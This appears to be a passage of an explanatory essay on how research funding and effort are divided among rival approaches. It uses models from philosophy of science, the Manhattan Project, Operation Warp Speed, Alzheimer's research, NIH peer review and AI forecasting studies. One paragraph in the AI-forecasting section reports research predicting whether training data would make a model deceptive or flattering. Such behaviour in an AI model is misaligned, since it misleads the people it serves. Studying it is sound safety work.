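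In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if someone else was a week behind. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this priority rule helps divide researchers efficiently among programmes when a second success adds little to the first. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that researchers who want credit have a reason to join the programme most likely to succeed, but also a reason to join one with fewer competitors, where they have a better chance of being first.

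Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards researchers for what they add to their own programme's chance of success. Marge rewards a success in full even if it duplicates another programme's. Suppose Kitcher's two methods could both succeed, and their chances were independent. Marge would still lead 100 researchers to split 57/43, but the best split would now be 63/37, because a success by the weaker method is more likely to duplicate one by the stronger method than the reverse. Strevens argued that the priority rule moves researchers towards the favourite and so closer to the best split. In this example, though, the best split raises the chance of a solution only from 68.1% to 68.2%, which is a weak reason to prefer one reward scheme to another.

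*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the case for the priority rule assumes findings can be replicated. If the first result may be wrong, a second team that gets the same result adds something valuable, but the priority rule gives that team little or no credit.

Strevens later looked at how the rule can go wrong. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he considered several possible causes of herding, in which one programme ends up with far more researchers than it should have. Crowding puts some newcomers off, but it does not cancel any bias researchers begin with towards one programme. He also pointed out that grant agencies can draw people into neglected areas and influence where junior researchers find jobs, though they have very little power compared with an imaginary superintendent who could assign everyone.

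### What researchers know about one another

All of this assumes that researchers know how many people are working on each approach and how its chance of success depends on that number. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens without this knowledge. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects with equal rewards and equal maximum chances of success, but one project needed more people to reach its maximum. The researchers followed Marge and changed projects whenever they expected a higher reward.

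In the first test, Muldoon and Weisberg placed the researchers at random on a surface 35 units across, where distance represented difficulty of communication. Each researcher could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain radius. When everyone could see all the choices, most researchers chose the harder project, as they should have. At a radius of 12 units, which covers about 37% of the surface, a majority chose the easier one. Below 7 units, or about 13% of the surface, nobody worked on the harder project.

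The simulated researchers counted only the colleagues they could see, so they underestimated how many people worked on each project. This led them to overestimate what they would add to the easy project, which gains most from each new person when it has few. Real researchers know that their field contains people they have never met, and could estimate the total from the ones they know. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that this would help, since researchers mostly know people who do similar work and seldom know how large their field is. Their doubts are reasonable, but they did not simulate researchers who make this correction, so their result that everyone ends up on one project may exaggerate the danger.

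In the second test, everyone could see everyone, but the researchers disagreed about how easy each project was. Their beliefs were right on average. The true easiness was 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one, which implies a best split of about 290 to 210. Muldoon and Weisberg then made the easier project easier still:

| Typical error in a researcher's belief | Misplaced when the easier project is at 0.03 | Misplaced when it is at 0.06 |
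|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | Over 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | Over 4% |
| 0.02 | 7% | Nearly 12% |

In each case too many people chose the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg called this considerable misallocation, but it may reduce the chance of success only slightly. In the example with 100 researchers, moving seven too many to the better method lowers the chance of success from 83.0% to 82.6%, and moving twelve too many lowers it to 81.7%. The errors in the last row are also very large, as big as the harder project's true easiness. Misallocation may be a bigger problem in small communities. With only 50 researchers, even the smallest errors misplaced about 17% of them, this time by putting too many on the harder project.

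When researchers had both problems, the division was worse than with either alone, as long as they could see a fair distance. At shorter distances it improved again, because some researchers who overestimated what they could add also happened to think the harder project was easy. Muldoon and Weisberg concluded that the priority rule could make the division worse in real communities. If too many people already choose the favourite because they are poorly informed, a rule that favours it further may leave nobody on the alternative.

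Kitcher expected the objection that researchers don't know these probabilities. He replied that they often have a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people, and that his model replaces this sense with numbers, much as philosophers do when they study how evidence supports theories. This is a fair defence of using probabilities, but it doesn't help if everyone's rough sense is wrong in the same direction, as it was in the first test.

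However, more communication can also make researchers less likely to reach the right answer. Weisberg describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which ten scientists tried to find out which of two hypotheses was true. They were right more often when each shared results with only two neighbours than when everyone shared with everyone, though the fully connected groups settled about five times faster. So it may help researchers to know what their colleagues are working on, but learning all their results too soon can lead researchers to agree before they have tested the alternatives.

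### Approaches that nobody has thought of yet

Kitcher's model suits a race to a single known goal. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, give the structure of DNA and the synthesis of the drug Taxol as examples of such races, but say that most research is different. In one of their cases, a group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, another built them into a strand, and a third calculated the strand's electronic properties. Each discovery gave the other groups something new to work on instead of ending the research.

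They modelled this kind of research as exploring a hilly landscape in fog. Each location is an approach, and its height is how important the approach's findings would be. Researchers learn the height of a location only by going there or by watching others. Communities of followers, who preferred approaches that others had tried, did worse than researchers who ignored one another. Communities of mavericks, who avoided those approaches, did far better than either, and adding some mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive. Others have criticised the assumption that researchers can move only to neighbouring approaches, so the model is better evidence for having some mavericks than for any particular number of them.

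*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) starts from something else that Kitcher's model leaves out. New theories come from the same researchers who develop the old ones, so none will appear unless some of those researchers spend time on new theories. The paper also describes work by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who found that a field can lock in to an inferior theory if each new supporter makes that theory more attractive to the next.

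In the unified model, researchers choose a theory with probability proportional to the value of contributing to it:

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

A is the number of people working on the theory, P is the number of contributions it has already had, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same thing. The value of joining a brand-new theory is always 1. If α is 1.5 and 100 researchers all work on one theory, the value of joining them starts far above 1 but falls to about 1 after ten rounds. More and more of them then try something new, and some of the new theories attract followers of their own. The field therefore goes through cycles and never settles into a permanent split between theories. A funder who saw nearly everyone on one approach would need to know whether the field had just adopted it or had been working on it for years.

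Shaw (2018) makes a more radical objection in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*. He argues that Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon all assume that people can predict the content of future research. Building on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he thinks this is possible much less often than they suppose, and he proposes distributing research funds by lottery.

A lottery would protect unpopular ideas from reviewers who underrate them, but the budget would still follow researchers' habits in choosing what to work on. If every application has the same chance and asks for the same amount, an approach's expected share of the budget equals its share of the applications. When 90% of researchers apply to work on the favourite, it gets about 90% of the money. A funder who wants a different division has to encourage other applications or run separate lotteries for different approaches, and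 then someone must again decide how much each approach should get.

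## What happened when large programmes backed several routes?

During the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government paid for several approaches to one urgent goal each time, and itself decided how to divide the money among them. Records survive of what the approaches cost. In Alzheimer's research, by contrast, no single body set the shares, and critics say that too much of the money went to one idea.

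### Five routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1942 physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, then called a pile.

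There were four main ways to separate uranium. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more easily. Electromagnetic separation uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium, and the lighter atoms' paths bend more. Centrifuges spin the gas, and thermal diffusion uses the difference between hot and cold surfaces in tall columns of liquid. Making plutonium was the fifth route.

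Expert opinion about these routes kept changing. Britain's MAUD committee recommended gaseous diffusion in July 1941 and dismissed the other four, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942), Vannevar Bush, who directed the US government's wartime research, said he expected to be able to pick the most promising methods by the next summer. His list of contracts included $100,000 for work towards a centrifuge pilot plant and $50,000 for the equivalent work on diffusion. Before the end of the year, the programme had dropped the centrifuge, and the diffusion plant was about to become the most expensive.

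In May 1942 a committee under the chemist James Conant recommended pushing four routes (all except thermal diffusion) towards full production. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) explains that the committee was unwilling to drop any of the four because it couldn't identify a clear front-runner. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant reasoned that backing one method might produce no bomb if he chose wrong, while backing all of them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Since several methods now looked likely to work, he thought Germany would probably find one too, and that a delay of three months could be fatal. The routes' good prospects therefore made him more willing to pay for all of them, because they made a race more likely.

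Conant also admitted to a less respectable reason. Scientists whose projects he turned down might complain to other leading physicists or to the public, which would have been disastrous for a secret programme.

When asked about the decision in *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), Conant remembered almost nothing of the meeting, but he pointed out that the committee had recommended an all-out effort only if the urgency justified it. The committee could compare routes to a bomb but couldn't judge whether a bomb was worth more than the other things the same workers and materials could produce. Conant thought only the President had enough information to decide that. He did remember the struggle for priorities. The project could get its labour and materials only by taking priority over other important war work, so the money it spent doesn't fully measure what the country gave up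 for it.

### How the ranking changed in a month

By the autumn the electromagnetic method was in the lead. Conant's committee considered backing it alone, but Conant talked the members out of doing so. In mid-November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge and decided to build the other three routes at full scale without pilot plants. They ranked gaseous diffusion below both the electromagnetic plant and the first pile.

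General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, then asked a committee of industrial engineers under Warren Lewis for a final review. It put gaseous diffusion first. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), which went to the country's leaders on 15 December, contains the Lewis committee's verdicts and the planned cost of each plant. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives what the plants had cost by the end of 1945:

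| Route | Judgement in 1942 | Planned cost of plant | Cost by end of 1945 | Share of the four plants' cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Best overall chance of success | $150 million | $512 million | 37% | Partly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Electromagnetic | Not practical at its present capacity | $10 million | $478 million | 34% | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
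| Plutonium | Many uncertainties, but possibly the earliest result | $100 million | $390 million | 28% | Fuelled the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | Too slow to make a major contribution | None | $16 million | 1% | Did the first stage of enrichment from late 1944 |
| Centrifuge | Less likely to succeed than any other | None | No plant | 0% | Cut back to limited research |

(The planned figures cover construction only, while the final ones include running the plants, so the table somewhat exaggerates the overruns.)

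The electromagnetic plant's planned share was 4%, but it ended up with 34%. The original $10 million was mostly meant to buy information rather than to develop the method for making bombs. A small plant could quickly supply about 100 grams of uranium-235 for measurements by physicists, who already thought it at least 95% likely that the material would explode. The Lewis committee calculated that producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 separating units, and wanted the method reconsidered if each unit could be made about five times as productive.

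Conant disagreed with the committee because the methods had differently shaped return curves. A gaseous diffusion plant would produce no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running. The electromagnetic method could produce some much earlier, and Conant thought it was the only one that might supply a bomb in 1944. Groves could also expand it one group of tanks at a time. In July 1943 the bomb designers warned that they might need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated, and Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic plant. He did so because the estimated requirement had risen and this route could most easily absorb more money, not because anyone had found it more likely to work than its rivals.

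There were also serious doubts about plutonium. The chemical company DuPont, which was going to build the plants, thought that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best of circumstances but unlikely. Conant was uneasy about planning a programme around an element that nobody had produced in visible quantities. Plutonium still got more than a quarter of the money, because it might be the fastest route and it avoided the need to separate uranium isotopes.

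The plutonium programme involved a similar choice. In late 1942 DuPont's engineers ranked four ways of cooling the pile, with helium first and ordinary water last. A few months later, new calculations showed that a chain reaction would be easier to sustain than expected, which made water practical. The engineers also had growing doubts about the equipment helium would need, and by the end of February 1943 they had chosen water. If the project had spent heavily on helium because it ranked first, most of that money would have been wasted.

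### Why the centrifuge was dropped

According to the Department of Energy, the centrifuge was dropped because a pilot plant looked impractical in the near future. The model machine kept breaking down because of severe vibrations, and a useful plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines.

Centrifuges later became the standard way of enriching uranium, but that doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The method had excellent intrinsic prospects but apparently a poor chance of producing enough material for a bomb by 1945, and the date mattered to the project. A peacetime funder with the same information and thirty years to wait might reasonably have given centrifuges the largest share of the budget.

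### How a $16 million plant came to matter

Bush and Conant looked at thermal diffusion in the summer of 1942 and decided it would take too long to contribute much. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, carried on with money from the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. Early in 1943 a review recommended expanding his work but not letting it replace gaseous diffusion, whose theory scientists understood better.

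By the spring of 1944 both large uranium plants were in trouble. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, and nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb designers, suggested to Groves that Abelson's method could supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running. It was cheap and quick to build partly because it could use steam from the power station nearing completion for the gaseous diffusion plant.

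When all three plants were working, they enriched uranium in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to between 1.1% and 23% as more of the plant came into use, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to as much as 90%. An increase from 0.7% to 0.9% in the first step meant that each kilogram entering the next plant contained over a quarter more uranium-235.

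According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Abelson later estimated that his plant had shortened the war by seven days. He was judging his own invention, so the estimate deserves some caution. But the Department of Energy puts spending on the whole project at $100 million a month by mid-1944. At that rate, the plant cost less than the project spent in five days, so saving a week would have paid for it even without counting the value of ending the war sooner.

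Thermal diffusion was worth far more as a first stage for existing plants than it would have been alone. The 1942 judgement could therefore have been right about it as a rival to the other methods and still have missed most of its value. Separate estimates of each route's chance of success couldn't have shown that value, because it came from combining the routes.

Combining the routes also changed what the project's success depended on. In late summer 1943 Groves had already redesigned the gaseous diffusion plant to supply partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic one. Routes that had begun as alternatives were now parts of a single production line, so a failure at the final stage would have affected all of them.

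Cost and urgency explain most of how the Manhattan Project divided its money. The three big routes needed enormous plants, and Groves thought time was more valuable than money. Beliefs about each route's chances explain why the centrifuge got no plant, but not the split among the others, whose ranking changed several times. Backing several routes was also useful because the barrier, the magnets and the piles could each fail for a different reason. However, the larger estimates of how much material a bomb needed hurt every route at once, and dividing the money differently could not have protected the project from that.

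The case for continuing with gaseous diffusion in 1944 is harder to judge. The Department of Energy mentions that Groves had already spent a great deal on it and that it might still succeed. Past spending is a reason to continue only if it lowers the remaining cost of getting the plant to work, and much of the construction was already done.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US health and defence departments started Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines sooner. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the government's audit office, GAO, the programme deliberately chose candidates that produced an immune response in different ways. It had six candidates, two for each of three technologies. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for a protein on the virus's surface, viral-vector vaccines use a different, modified virus to deliver such instructions, and protein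 vaccines contain pieces of the protein itself.

Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists federal contracts for these six and for a seventh candidate, from Merck and IAVI, which another federal programme supported. The shares and the numbers of people below follow from its figures for 1 March 2021:

| Candidate | Technology | Contract value | Share | People the doses would cover | Status |
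|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | 33% | 150 million | 95% effective, authorised |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.89 billion | 32% | 150 million | 94.5% effective, authorised |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.07 billion | 11% | 50 million | Still in early trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.60 billion | 9% | 50 million | 95.6% effective, in final trials |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 8% | 100 million | 72% effective, authorised |
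| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.20 billion | 7% | 150 million | 70% effective, in final trials |
| Merck/IAVI | Viral vector | $0.04 billion | 0.2% | None | Abandoned in January 2021 |

Most of this money paid for doses, so the split doesn't show that mRNA was a two-to-one favourite to succeed. Only about $1.5 billion, or 8% of the total, was for development, and Pfizer received none of that. The protein vaccines got 20% of the total but only 2% of the development money, so which of two vaccine types received more can depend on whether one compares total or development funding.

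Prices explain a lot of the rest. AstraZeneca's contract would have covered three times as many people as Sanofi's for a little over half as much money. Its doses cost $4 each, while Sanofi's cost about $20. If the shares were based on how many people each vaccine could protect, AstraZeneca's would be 23% instead of 7%.

The shares also changed as results came in. In late December 2020 the Congressional Research Service (2020) listed $1.9 billion for Pfizer and about $4.1 billion for Moderna. Over the next ten weeks, with both vaccines already authorised, the government added about $5.9 billion to these two contracts. If the other contracts were the same in December as in March, the mRNA share rose from 48% to 65%. Even the December share partly reflects hindsight, because both companies had already reported strong results. Much of the spending that looks like a successful bet on mRNA therefore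 bought vaccines that already worked.

The riskier decision was to pay for factories and doses before the trials had finished, when a company would normally wait. Starting early wastes some money on products nobody can use, but the products that work arrive sooner. This is Nelson's argument for building several prototypes, except that here the expensive stage also went ahead in parallel.

### The economists' case for buying more

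*Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a government should buy in this situation. It argues that companies are unlikely to build as much capacity, or build it as quickly, as would be best for society. Covid-19 caused trillions of dollars in losses, and a vaccine maker receives only a small part of the benefit from ending them.

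Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, conclude that governments should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while leaving companies some reward for speed. Consider a hypothetical company that spends $100 million on a factory and has a 25% chance of success. If the government paid only for a vaccine that worked, it would have to promise at least $400 million to keep the company from losing money on average. A government that pays for the factory itself can promise less, and the company can start building straight away. The government still has to tie some payment to results, because a company that has already been paid has less reason to hurry.

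The group also worked out which vaccines different kinds of country should invest in. Their *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* first chooses the best portfolio of candidates for a buyer, then considers worldwide demand and supply. The second step matters because countries that all buy more candidates may compete for the same factories and materials.

Buying candidates that will probably fail can be justified when the potential losses are large enough. The seven US contracts totalled $18.2 billion, or 1.8% of $1 trillion, so they would have been worth their price if they raised the chance of avoiding a $1 trillion loss by two percentage points. Sanofi's contract alone would have needed to raise it by only about 0.2 points. When potential losses are this large, a government can reasonably buy almost every credible candidate, and each one's share of the budget then mostly reflects its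 price.

Candidates that use the same technology can fail together, which is the reason to choose several technologies and not just several companies. In an invented example, each technology has a 60% chance of working against the virus, and each candidate has a 50% chance of succeeding if its technology works. Six candidates using one technology would then give a 59% chance of at least one vaccine, while two candidates in each of three technologies would give 83%.

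So urgency explains why the government bought early, overlap explains the mix of technologies, and price and trial results explain most of the final shares. The contracts give little evidence of how officials rated each candidate's chances in the summer of 2020, when those beliefs would have been most useful to know.

### Alzheimer's and the amyloid hypothesis

People who worry about concentrated research funding often point to Alzheimer's disease. The amyloid hypothesis holds that the disease begins when protein fragments called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. Critics say companies and grant reviewers favoured this idea so strongly for decades that other possible causes, such as inflammation and infection, got too little attention.

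For years, antibodies designed to remove amyloid, including bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in large trials. Then in 2022 a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's found that another antibody, lecanemab, slowed their decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice it. A second antibody, donanemab, later had a broadly similar effect. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain.

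Defenders of the concentration on amyloid have better evidence from genetics than from the drug trials. Rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's at an early age, and another rare mutation that reduces its production seems to protect against the disease. Defenders also argue that many of the failed drugs removed too little amyloid or were given too late in the disease.

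Failed trials are a stronger reason to leave a field when the drugs tested had a good chance of working if the hypothesis behind them was correct. Suppose a funder thinks a hypothesis is 60% likely to be right and tests a drug that could work only if it is. If the drug had an 80% chance of working under a correct hypothesis, its failure should lower the funder's confidence to 23%. If the drug was weak and had only a 20% chance, its failure should lower confidence only to 55%, and five independent failures of that kind would still leave it at 33%.

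Belief in the leading hypothesis probably explains more of the concentration here than in the other two cases, since there was no comparable deadline and the genetic evidence was persuasive. A single late-stage trial with over a thousand patients can also cost as much as many laboratory projects, so amyloid could take up a much larger share of the money than of the ideas being tested. No single organisation sets these shares. A company testing its own antibody has little reason to care that three others are testing the same hypothesis, although a funder of the whole field should care a great deal.

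The success of lecanemab makes it more likely that amyloid plays some part in Alzheimer's disease, but critics can accept that and still think the last hundred million dollars would have done more good elsewhere. To answer them, someone would have to estimate what the neglected approaches could have achieved with the money, without any results to observe.

### What one result can show

A single success is weak evidence of how likely success was beforehand. If one adviser had given the Manhattan Project a 30% chance of producing a bomb before the war ended and another had given it 90%, someone who trusted them equally should still think, after the success, that there was a 25% chance the first adviser had been right. Five of the seven vaccine candidates had reported at least 70% effectiveness by March 2021. If each had an independent 30% chance, five or more successes would happen only about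 3% of the time. But all seven were aimed at the same virus, and if it was simply an easy target, the five successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

It's even harder to tell whether the money was well divided. Conant's case for funding everything depended on the fear that Germany was up to a year ahead. Bush admitted in his December 1942 report that such comparisons were almost pure speculation, and Germany turned out never to have come close to a bomb. But the people deciding believed the work was urgent, and paying for several routes may have been the right choice given what they knew, regardless of what was learned afterwards.

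The programmes people remember are also a biased sample. If a hundred crash programmes each funded several routes and had a 20% chance of success, about twenty would succeed. If historians then wrote mainly about those twenty, readers would get the impression that funding several routes nearly always works. To find out whether it helps, a researcher would need to include the failures, along with similar programmes that put all their money into one route.

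## How reliable are estimates of a programme's chance of success?

Most of the rules so far depend on an estimate of a programme's chance of success. A single success or failure is little evidence of whether the estimate was good, so researchers test forecasts on large numbers of projects. The largest tests use grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score applications for medical research. The NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order.

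### Review scores and later results

Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. A review panel score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. So the panels learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. The panels were best at spotting rare successes, since the same difference in score was associated with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited.

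Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, picking the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One in six grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

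The range of scores explains some of the disagreement, since it is easier to tell strong proposals from weak ones than to rank the strong ones. The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. Li and Agha's grants received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse lowered the expected number of citations by about 54, less than a tenth of the standard deviation in citations. Squaring that fraction shows that scores explained roughly 1% of the variation, much as in the narrower group. NIH scores are therefore quite informative about the average of many grants but almost useless for predicting the result of a single grant.

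Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could just identify the top 20% of applications, and the NIH could then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. This would save a lot of work, but it would also discard the panels' judgement among the top applications, where it may matter most. Li and Agha estimate that a grant with a score near 0 produces about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than a grant with a score of 10, a difference as large as the average grant's total output of such papers.

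Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither shows how many good proposals the panels turned down. They are also of little use for setting budget shares, because a percentile compares an application with others that the same committee reviewed. A committee for a hopeless field would give as many good percentiles as one for a field close to a cure.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

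AI experiments are quicker to check than medical research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts which of two ideas for reaching the same research goal had performed better on standard tests. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that had learned from 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up older papers was right 64.4% of the time.

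That is 29 correct answers against 22, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, and the 45 pairs were deliberately chosen to be difficult. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system reached 77%, while models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also reports 77% for a small model trained on past results, compared with 61% for GPT-5. It left out pairs with nearly equal results, so a funder choosing between close rivals should expect lower accuracy.

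Newer language models can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). The weakest model's R² was 0.13. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They closed half the gap between a naive guess, that the next score would equal the last one, and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

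Some forecasts bear directly on AI safety. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether training a model on a given dataset would make it more deceptive, flattering or otherwise badly behaved. On the measure that gave NIH scores 54%, the best model scored 65% when asked directly. The score rose to 80% with a system that combined a model's reading of the data with other evidence, including how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs.

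Being able to predict results doesn't guarantee good choices about what to test. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose 415 experiments, predict whether each would meet a stated threshold, and rank them. A separate AI agent then tried to run them all. The models' predictions beat a simple base rate, but the experiments they ranked first were not measurably better than the ones they wrote first.

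Kanke also found that success could depend on the threshold a model had set. In one case, four sets of agents tested the same idea, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three sets had required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A funder comparing programmes' chances of success has the same problem if programme leaders choose their own goals.

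People may be able to tell when their forecasts are unreliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a study of experiments in the natural sciences, experts' accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered predictable. The language models in the study were much worse at judging their own reliability. It therefore makes sense to ask experts how predictable a result is as well as what they expect it to be.

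None of these studies tested forecasts of whether a whole research programme would reach its goal in ten or twenty years. Long-range forecasters get far less feedback, so their estimates are probably worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Asking experts about several budgets

To work out marginal value, a funder needs estimates at several budgets. Energy researchers obtain them through expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists in a structured way what different levels of funding would achieve. Suppose an expert gives these chances of success for two invented programmes, E and F, on separate problems:

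| Budget | Programme E | Programme F |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 8% |
| $20 million | 30% | 15% |
| $40 million | 36% | 28% |

If the two successes are equally valuable and the funder has $60 million, F should get $40 million and E $20 million, because increasing a programme's funding from $20 million to $40 million adds 13 percentage points to F's chance of success but only 6 to E's. As with programmes C and D, the programme less likely to succeed gets the larger share.

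*Expert views and disagreements about potential energy technology R&D* combines three elicitation projects, run by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and the Italian research institute FEEM. Experts estimated how public research spending would change the cost of nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, bioelectricity and biofuels by 2030. For most of these technologies, the median estimate was a cost reduction of around 20%. Because the medians are so similar, a funder has little reason to favour one technology, and the choice depends heavily on which experts the funder believes.

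An earlier version, *Too Early to Pick Winners*, concludes that this disagreement is a reason to diversify, but disagreement alone isn't enough. Suppose half the experts value a standard investment in solar power at 100 and one in nuclear power at 20, while the other half value them at 20 and 90. A funder who trusts both groups equally gets averages of 60 and 55. If the last dollar is as useful as the first, solar should get everything. If returns diminish logarithmically, it should get 52%. The disagreement brings the averages closer together, but the funder splits the money because of diminishing returns.

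Some researchers avoid averaging the experts' estimates. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022) covers five technologies with three possible levels of investment in each, for a total of 243 portfolios. The method rules out a portfolio if another one is better whichever of three elicitation projects the funder believes, and then looks for investments that recur among the remaining portfolios. This can identify investments that make sense by everyone's estimates. But when the experts disagree a lot, it may leave many portfolios, and the funder still has to choose one.

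In *The Value of Advanced Energy Funding*, 26 experts estimated the effect of ten years of extra US funding on costs in 2035. The average reduction was 29% for advanced geothermal power and for removing carbon dioxide from the air, 25% for nuclear power, 16% for short-term energy storage and 9% for gas power with carbon capture. To turn these figures into budget shares, a funder would also need to know how much money each technology received and how much a cheaper version would be worth.

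### The optimiser's curse

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. A programme can come top because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and often both are true. If ten programmes each have a 20% chance of success and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 35%, although that programme is no better than the rest.

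To correct for this, the funder should move each estimate towards the typical chance for programmes of that kind. If the typical chance is 10%, the estimate is 50%, and both deserve equal weight, the result is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

Equal weight is right when errors in the estimates are about as large as the real differences between programmes. More generally, the estimate's weight should be

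(variance of true chances) / (variance of true chances + variance of errors)

If a programme's estimated chance of success is 50%, the typical chance for programmes of its kind is 10%, and the errors in such estimates are twice as large as the real differences between programmes, the estimate gets a weight of one fifth and the corrected chance is 18%. It is hard to decide which programmes are of the same kind, and the choice affects the result. Giving the estimate and the typical chance equal weight yields 30% if the typical chance is 10%, but 40% if it is 30%. For a new approach, it may be unclear which typical chance to use.

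When every estimate gets the same weight, the correction changes the programmes' shares but not their ranking. Under the proportional rule, programmes with estimates of 50% and 10% would get 83% and 17% of the money. Averaging each estimate equally with a typical chance of 10% gives corrected chances of 30% and 10%, so the shares become 75% and 25%.

Correcting estimates for their reliability can change how programmes rank if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the base rate of success is 10%. A speculative programme's estimate of 50% gets a quarter of the weight and a familiar programme's estimate of 30% gets three quarters, with the remaining weight in each case going to the base rate. The corrected chances are 20% and 25%, so the familiar programme now ranks higher.

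Bansal and colleagues' results contain an example of the curse that is easy to miss. They report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a result improved by 2 standard deviations, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a funder sees the prediction first and has to guess the result. For that purpose the same predictions were too large, as one can see by dividing R² by the slope of Bansal and colleagues' fitted line:

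| Model | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

A funder who used the best model should therefore cut its predictions by about a fifth. The predictions would still be useful for choosing. If results follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available, which is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. By the same formula, choosing grants by NIH score within the top 20% would achieve about 9% of the possible gain. (Citations are so unevenly distributed that this is only a rough comparison.)

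### What a wrong split costs

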